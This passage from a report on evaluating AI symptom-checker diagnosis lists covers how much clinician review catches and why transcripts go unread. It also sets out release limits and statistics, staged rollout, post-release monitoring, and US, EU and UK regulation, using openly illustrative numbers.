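errors left = 50 × [u + (1 − u) × (1 − c)]

If reviewers read every list and catch 80% of 50 errors, 10 remain. But in the AMIE study, clinic doctors reported in 16 of 60 returned surveys that they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. If reviewers left the same share of lists (27%) unread and caught 80% of the errors in the rest, about 21 errors would remain.

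| Lists unread | Errors caught in lists that reviewers read | Serious errors left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 10 |
| 0% | 50% | 25 |
| 27% | 80% | 21 |
| 55% | 80% | 32 |

The last row allows for the 38 doctors who did not return a survey. If none of them read the transcript, 54 of 98 visits (55%) went ahead without it. The true figure could be as low as 16% if they all read it. The physicians who supervised the chats missed none, so the problem arose at the later appointments, not during live supervision. Transcripts went unread partly because research staff had to store and email each one by hand, and they often arrived outside the time doctors set aside for preparation.

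Requiring clinician approval changes the harm an unread list can cause. If the software holds each list until a clinician opens it, the unread 27% leave 267 people waiting, and only about seven errors reach patients. If the software releases lists automatically after a time limit, the 21 errors still reach patients. A developer who describes a product as "clinician-reviewed" should have to state which of these the software does.

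Reviewers can also add errors. If they wrongly delete a dangerous condition from 1% of the 950 sound lists, they create nine or ten new errors, about as many as they missed. This is a realistic concern, since physicians who worked only from SymptomAI's transcripts produced less accurate lists than SymptomAI did. A second reviewer would reduce the 10 missed errors to two, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. If the first reviewer missed the 10 errors because they looked plausible, the second will probably miss most of them too.

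The 50 errors and the 80% catch rate are invented, and a tester has to replace them with measurements. Testers can measure the catch rate directly by adding lists with known errors to the reviewers' queue, using simulated patients so that no real patient receives one. Measuring a catch rate of about 80% to within eight percentage points takes around 96 such lists. They should be rare and spread over several weeks, because reviewers who expect an error in every tenth list will read more carefully than usual. Some of the errors should be omissions, which are harder to notice than a strange diagnosis because the reviewer has to think of what is missing.

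### What the review should require

The clinician needs the patient's words as well as the system's summary, because the summary may have left out the sweating. The screen should also show the exact text that the patient will read. The model's full reasoning is less useful. AMIE's researchers withheld it from the clinic doctors because it was too long to read before a visit. They also doubt it would have improved diagnosis, because AMIE's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

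Before the list appears, the reviewer should read the conversation and record how urgently the patient needs care and which dangerous conditions are possible. This takes perhaps a minute. It won't prevent automation bias by itself, since the students had also committed to an answer before they saw the model's. But it lets the software compare the reviewer's first view with the final decision. If a reviewer first writes "heart attack" and then approves a list without it, the software should prompt them for a reason.

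A tester could easily check whether the extra minute is worthwhile by randomly assigning reviewers to see the list either immediately or only after recording their view. Both groups would receive the same kinds of planted error. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80% takes about 290 planted errors per group. The tester should also count the sound lists that each group makes worse.

A reviewer can safely add a dangerous condition or make the advice more urgent based on the transcript alone, so the review process should allow it. To remove a dangerous condition or make the advice less urgent, the reviewer should have to name the finding that excludes the condition, and contact the patient if the transcript does not contain that finding.

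For every list, the record should include the reviewer's first view, each change with its reason, any contact with the patient, and when the reviewer opened and released the list. A long transcript approved in four seconds counts as unread. The record also matters for legal responsibility, which depends partly on whether the reviewer had a real opportunity to check the list.

The system should alert a clinician immediately, without waiting for the list to reach the front of the queue, in any of these situations:

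- The dangerous conditions together exceed the threshold for emergency care. The patient should already have the emergency advice on screen.
- The conversation reveals that the patient belongs to a group the product was not tested on, such as pregnant women in AMIE's case.
- The patient has not answered a question that separates a dangerous cause from a harmless one.
- Repeated runs of the same case produce different urgency advice.
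- The patient reports getting worse while waiting.
- No clinician has opened the list within the time limit. The patient should then see where to get care and which symptoms should not wait, and the list should stay on hold.

### Which lists could go out without review

The main objection to reviewing every list is that there are too few clinicians. If one in ten of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week received a list of possible diagnoses, and each list took three minutes to check, the work would take 1.5 million hours a week, or the full working time of 37,500 clinicians. Many of those clinicians would have to come from the practices whose long waits lead people to use chatbots.

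Universal review could also fail some of the people it is meant to protect, those who turn to AI because they cannot pay for a visit. If one product holds its list for clinician review and passes on the cost, they can switch to one that doesn't. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that an unreviewed list is better than what these people would otherwise use, and the Oxford trial gives reason to doubt that.

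A common compromise is to review only high-risk cases. Suppose a filter selects 200 of the 1,000 lists, and those 200 contain 35 of the 50 serious errors. If clinicians read all 200 and catch 80% of the errors in them, they stop 28 errors, and the other 22 reach patients. They would stop about as many errors if they were assigned all 1,000 lists and left 27% unread, but they would have to read 733 lists instead of 200. A small queue that clinicians read in full can therefore be about as safe as a large one that they partly ignore.

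The filter that decides which lists a clinician reviews is critical. It should apply fixed rules to what the patient reported, regardless of the model's diagnosis. For example, any new chest pain in an adult would go to a clinician, even if the list contains nothing worse than muscle strain. The model's confidence is a poor filter because models are often confident when they are wrong. The system's own urgency rating is not much better, because a system that wrongly calls chest tightness "probably reflux" will also rate the case as low-risk.

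Brodeur and colleagues expect studies with continued physician oversight to identify the kinds of case that an AI system can handle alone. That is the right order, so a developer would begin by having clinicians review every list, then count the serious errors for each type of complaint, and stop routine review only where the error rate is low enough. Routine review might end after several thousand lists for sore throat in a healthy adult, but might always be needed for dizziness in patients over 65.

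Clinicians would still have to read a random sample of the lists that the filter lets through, because those lists contain the errors that no rule anticipated. In the example, 800 lists containing 15 serious errors go out unreviewed each week. A 5% sample is 40 lists and would be expected to include fewer than one of those errors, so finding none in a given week is very little evidence that the filter is working. Reviewers who catch 80% of serious errors would need about 40 weeks to read 1,600 lists and find about 24 errors, which is barely enough to tell whether the filter is getting worse.

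## Deciding on release and monitoring use

Clinician review lowers the number of errors that reach patients, but someone still has to decide how many are acceptable. The developer should set that limit before testing, because a team that has just measured a miss rate of 1.8% will easily find reasons to accept 2%.

### Setting the limits

The first step is to write down the intended use: who the product is for, which complaints and languages it covers, and what it shows. The evidence has to match that statement. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a primary care system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters in which the system's confidence reached a set level. Below that level, agreement was 87.0%. A company that released the system without the same cut-off could not claim 96.3% agreement.

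The limits should follow from the harm that clinicians and patients are willing to accept. Suppose they decide that at most 10 in every 100,000 lists may tell a person with an emergency to wait. If 1% of users have an emergency, those lists include 1,000 emergencies, so the system may miss at most 1% of them. A full set of limits might look like this, with equally illustrative figures:

| Measure | Limit for release |
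| --- | --- |
| Emergencies that get less urgent advice | 95% upper limit below 1% |
| Harmless complaints sent to an emergency department | Below 15% |
| Laypeople who choose to wait in an emergency case | Fewer than among people using their normal sources |
| Under-triage in each language and age group | 95% upper limit below 3% |

The product has to meet every limit, because few false alarms do not make up for missed heart attacks.

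### Comparing with what people would otherwise do

Without the product, some people would search the web, some would wait, and some would call a doctor. The same advice can help one group and harm another. In this invented example, all the people are having an emergency:

| Without the product, the person would | Share of people | Get emergency care without it | Get emergency care with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
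| Search the web | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Wait | 30% | 20% | 75% |
| Call a doctor | 20% | 95% | 75% |
| Everyone | 100% | 55% | 75% |

The product helps overall, but people who would have called a doctor are worse off. A developer could reduce that harm by telling anyone who was about to call a doctor to still do so. The overall gain also needs proof, since people in the Oxford trial judged urgency no better with an LLM than with their usual sources.

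### What a study without serious events proves

If the true rate of serious events is p, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If no safety stops occur in 100 patients' chats, as happened with AMIE, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Each event that occurs raises this limit, making it harder to show that the rate is acceptably low.

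| Serious events seen | 95% upper limit in 100 patients | Patients needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 6,300 |

Even 3,000 event-free patients are weak evidence about emergencies. If 1% of them had an emergency, the study included only 30 emergencies, a tenth of the 300 needed to meet the 1% limit even with no misses. Reaching 300 would take about 30,000 ordinary users, so most of this evidence has to come from the separate set of emergency cases.

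A rule that allows no events will also reject good systems. A system with a true rate of 1 in 3,000, three times better than the limit, has only a 37% chance of having no events in 3,000 patients. Allowing up to two events in 6,300 patients raises its chance of passing to 65% and provides equally strong evidence that a system that passes meets the limit.

The acceptable rate also depends on the number of users. If 30 million people a week received a list, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 30,000 serious events a week.

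### When US law treats the list as a medical device

In US law, software that its maker intends for diagnosing disease is a medical device unless an exclusion applies. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 29 January, explains an exclusion for some software that supports health professionals' decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that gives a clinician a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. But software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers does meet the definition of a device, so showing the same differential diagnosis to a patient instead of a doctor can change the software's legal status.

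FDA does not enforce its rules on every device, however. Its 2022 policy on device software exempts two kinds of patient-facing tool in practice:

- tools that use a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a professional
- questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility

Under the same policy, FDA still actively oversees software that gives patients a diagnosis specific to them. The invented 52-year-old's list has features of both exempt and overseen software. It names possible conditions, but it also attaches personal probabilities and comes from an open-ended conversation. FDA justifies the exemption on the grounds that the risk is low, which is hard to argue for a list that puts the chance of an emergency at 13%.

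Developers cannot avoid this by relying on the rules for general wellness products. According to Foley's *Digital Health Policy*, a summary of FDA's January 2026 guidance, notifications from such products must not name a disease or include a diagnosis.

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It rates risk by how strongly the software directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of an error would be. In one example, which closely matches the invented patient, advice on whether to go to an emergency department for chest pain ranks as high-risk even though the software only provides information, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that tools for patients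 may also need tighter controls because users are less able to recognise errors.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces the paper, describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper also does not settle which generative AI functions are devices, and formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Until then, FDA's decisions on individual products give some indication of its approach. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, which Innolitics describes as a conversational front end to a fixed protocol, used under clinician supervision. UpDoc is much narrower than a chatbot that suggests diagnoses for any symptom.

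### State, European and British rules

State laws on AI in health care mostly concern disclosure. Since January 2025, California has required clinics and doctors' offices to label AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Since January 2026, it has also barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional. Texas requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care, and Illinois bars AI from providing therapy. None of these laws sets an accuracy standard for a list of diagnoses.

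The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, which requires an outside body to assess it. If a wrong decision could cause death, the software belongs in class III, the strictest. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need such an assessment. The version adopted in 2024 applied those duties from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. A developer should confirm the date in force before planning a European release.

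In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers symptom checkers in *Appendix 1* of its guidance on stand-alone software. Its examples of software that may be a medical device include tools that show some of the conditions that match the user's symptoms and tools that indicate how likely a match is, and the invented list does both.

### What a disclaimer changes

A label such as "for information, not diagnosis" is evidence of what a maker intends, but it isn't decisive. Under the US rule that FDA quotes in its 2022 policy, regulators can also consider advertising and the circumstances of distribution, including whether the maker knows that people use the product for another purpose. Similarly, adding "talk to your doctor" to the output may not make its advice less directive, according to the discussion paper described in Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future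 of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

There is little evidence on whether disclaimers change what users do. They don't stop people from asking chatbots what is causing their symptoms, but they might still make some users more careful. A tester can find out by randomly assigning people to see the same list of possible diagnoses with or without the disclaimer, using both correct and faulty lists. If the same share of people seek care in both groups, the disclaimer should not count as a safety measure. It could also do harm, since a person who reads "not for emergencies" and then gets an answer may conclude that their symptoms aren't an emergency.

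### Releasing in stages

FDA's discussion paper describes five ways to confirm test results under more realistic conditions: past cases, hidden outputs on live cases, trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study. It does not propose a prospective study for every product. A staged release can build on the same methods:

| Stage | Who receives the list | Condition for moving on | Rule for stopping |
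| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent running | Only the test team | Misses on real messages stay within the limit | The system misses an emergency that a simple fixed rule would catch |
| Supervised use | Patients, after a clinician approves it | Clinicians rarely need to correct serious errors | A list reaches a patient without approval |
| Limited conditions | Patients with complaints that passed earlier stages | Follow-up shows serious events below the limit | Serious events reach a preset number |
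| Wider use | Everyone covered by the intended use | | Any limit fails in a retest or for any group of patients |

In silent running, the system reads messages that patients have sent to a clinic, but nobody uses its lists of possible diagnoses for care. This tests the system on patients' real wording without exposing them to bad advice. However, the system can't ask the patients questions, so its interviewing remains untested. Someone on the team must be ready to alert the clinic if the system flags an emergency that the clinic has overlooked.

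The preset number of serious events that stops a stage should allow for chance. If the acceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, a stage with 1,000 users could stop automatically at the fourth serious event. A system with exactly that rate would reach four events only about 2% of the time, while one with a rate of 5 in 1,000 would do so about 73% of the time. Because four people would be seriously harmed before this rule stopped the stage, the team should also investigate every serious event and pause at the first one whose cause could recur.

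Someone who does not report to the product team should have the power to stop the tool. The team also needs a page ready to show users during a pause, with advice on where to get care and which symptoms need prompt care.

### Monitoring after release

Surveying users will miss much of the harm. Suppose 20 of 10,000 users suffer a serious delay, 9% of users answer a follow-up survey (roughly the share of SymptomAI users who reported a diagnosis), and harmed users are half as likely as others to answer. The team would then expect to learn of about one of the 20 delays. A better method is to pick 1,000 users at random, get their consent at sign-up, and check their health records for diagnoses, admissions and deaths. If the team finds no serious events among them, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of such events is 0.3%.

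Independent clinicians should also read a sample of transcripts, which FDA's discussion paper lists as a monitoring option. Each group needs its own sample because a simple random sample would include too few transcripts from small groups. If 2% of users write in Spanish, 500 random transcripts would include about ten in Spanish.

Users and clinicians need an easy way to report harm, such as a button in the chat. US makers of regulated devices have to report serious harm to FDA. But FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on the symptom tools exempted by its 2022 policy, so keeping a register of harm from those tools may be voluntary.

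Testers should repeat the evaluation after any change to the model, instructions, search method or safety filters, and compare the results with the original ones. They should record the version tested with each result, because the product may soon change. In the ChatGPT Health dispute, for example, OpenAI moved free users to a newer model within months of the test. New failures can also be missed if testers compare only averages. If the old and new versions each miss three of 300 emergencies, but different ones, the miss rate is unchanged while three kinds of patient are newly at risk. Testers should therefore read every case in which the new version did worse.

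A supplier may change the model without warning. Innolitics recommends contracts that lock the model version and require notice of updates, and it has proposed rerunning a performance test every night. FDA already lets makers describe some planned changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan, but Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI are hard to specify beforehand.

### Reporting standards

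Reporting standards are checklists of what a study should disclose. The right one depends on the design:

| Type of study | Standard |
| --- | --- |
| Chatbots giving health advice | CHART |
| LLMs in health care generally | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Diagnostic accuracy of AI | STARD-AI |
| Early use with real patients | DECIDE-AI |
| Randomised trial | CONSORT-AI, with SPIRIT-AI for the protocol |

A study that follows its checklist perfectly can still be poorly designed, but readers can at least see the model version, the exact prompts and the exclusions.

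### Approval first or evidence from use

Sivanathan and colleagues want proof before any system triages patients without a clinician. They argue that tests should include incomplete histories and penalise missed emergencies more than false alarms. They cite 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which models received as little as 20% of the history. The share of cases that the models identified as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. They also cite a review of 4,609 studies of medical LLMs that found only 19 prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

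Others stress the harm delay can do. In *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Dullabh, Zott and colleagues (2026) see a role for AI as a first point of guidance where clinicians are scarce, although they also call for independent testing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly designed framework could keep useful tools from patients. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, argues that monitoring catches failures nobody predicted, whereas a study before release covers one fixed version of a tool.

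The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring. MedTech Dive reports that the agency is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation. But FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the proposed controls after release may require new legal powers. Accepting that uncertainty is also a bad trade for missed emergencies unless the company follows patients' records, because people harmed at home may never report it.

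The harm from delaying release depends on whether the product helps. Suppose a million people a year would use it, 10,000 of them with an emergency. If it raised the share who get emergency care from 55% to 75%, as in the invented example, each month of delay would leave about 170 people without that care. If it instead lowered the share by five points, each month of use would stop about 40 people from getting emergency care. A randomised test with written cases could detect the 20-point gain with about 85 people per group, and the five-point fall with about 1,560. Such a test could take weeks, so the harm from a years-long approval process is a weak argument for skipping the test.

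Strict approval requirements could also backfire if they applied only to products sold as symptom checkers, because users could switch to a general chatbot that gives the same list with a disclaimer. There is also disagreement about who should be responsible for these tools. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers accountable for the devices' safety and performance. Their case is especially strong when a chatbot gives a list directly to a patient, since no doctor has had a chance to correct it.
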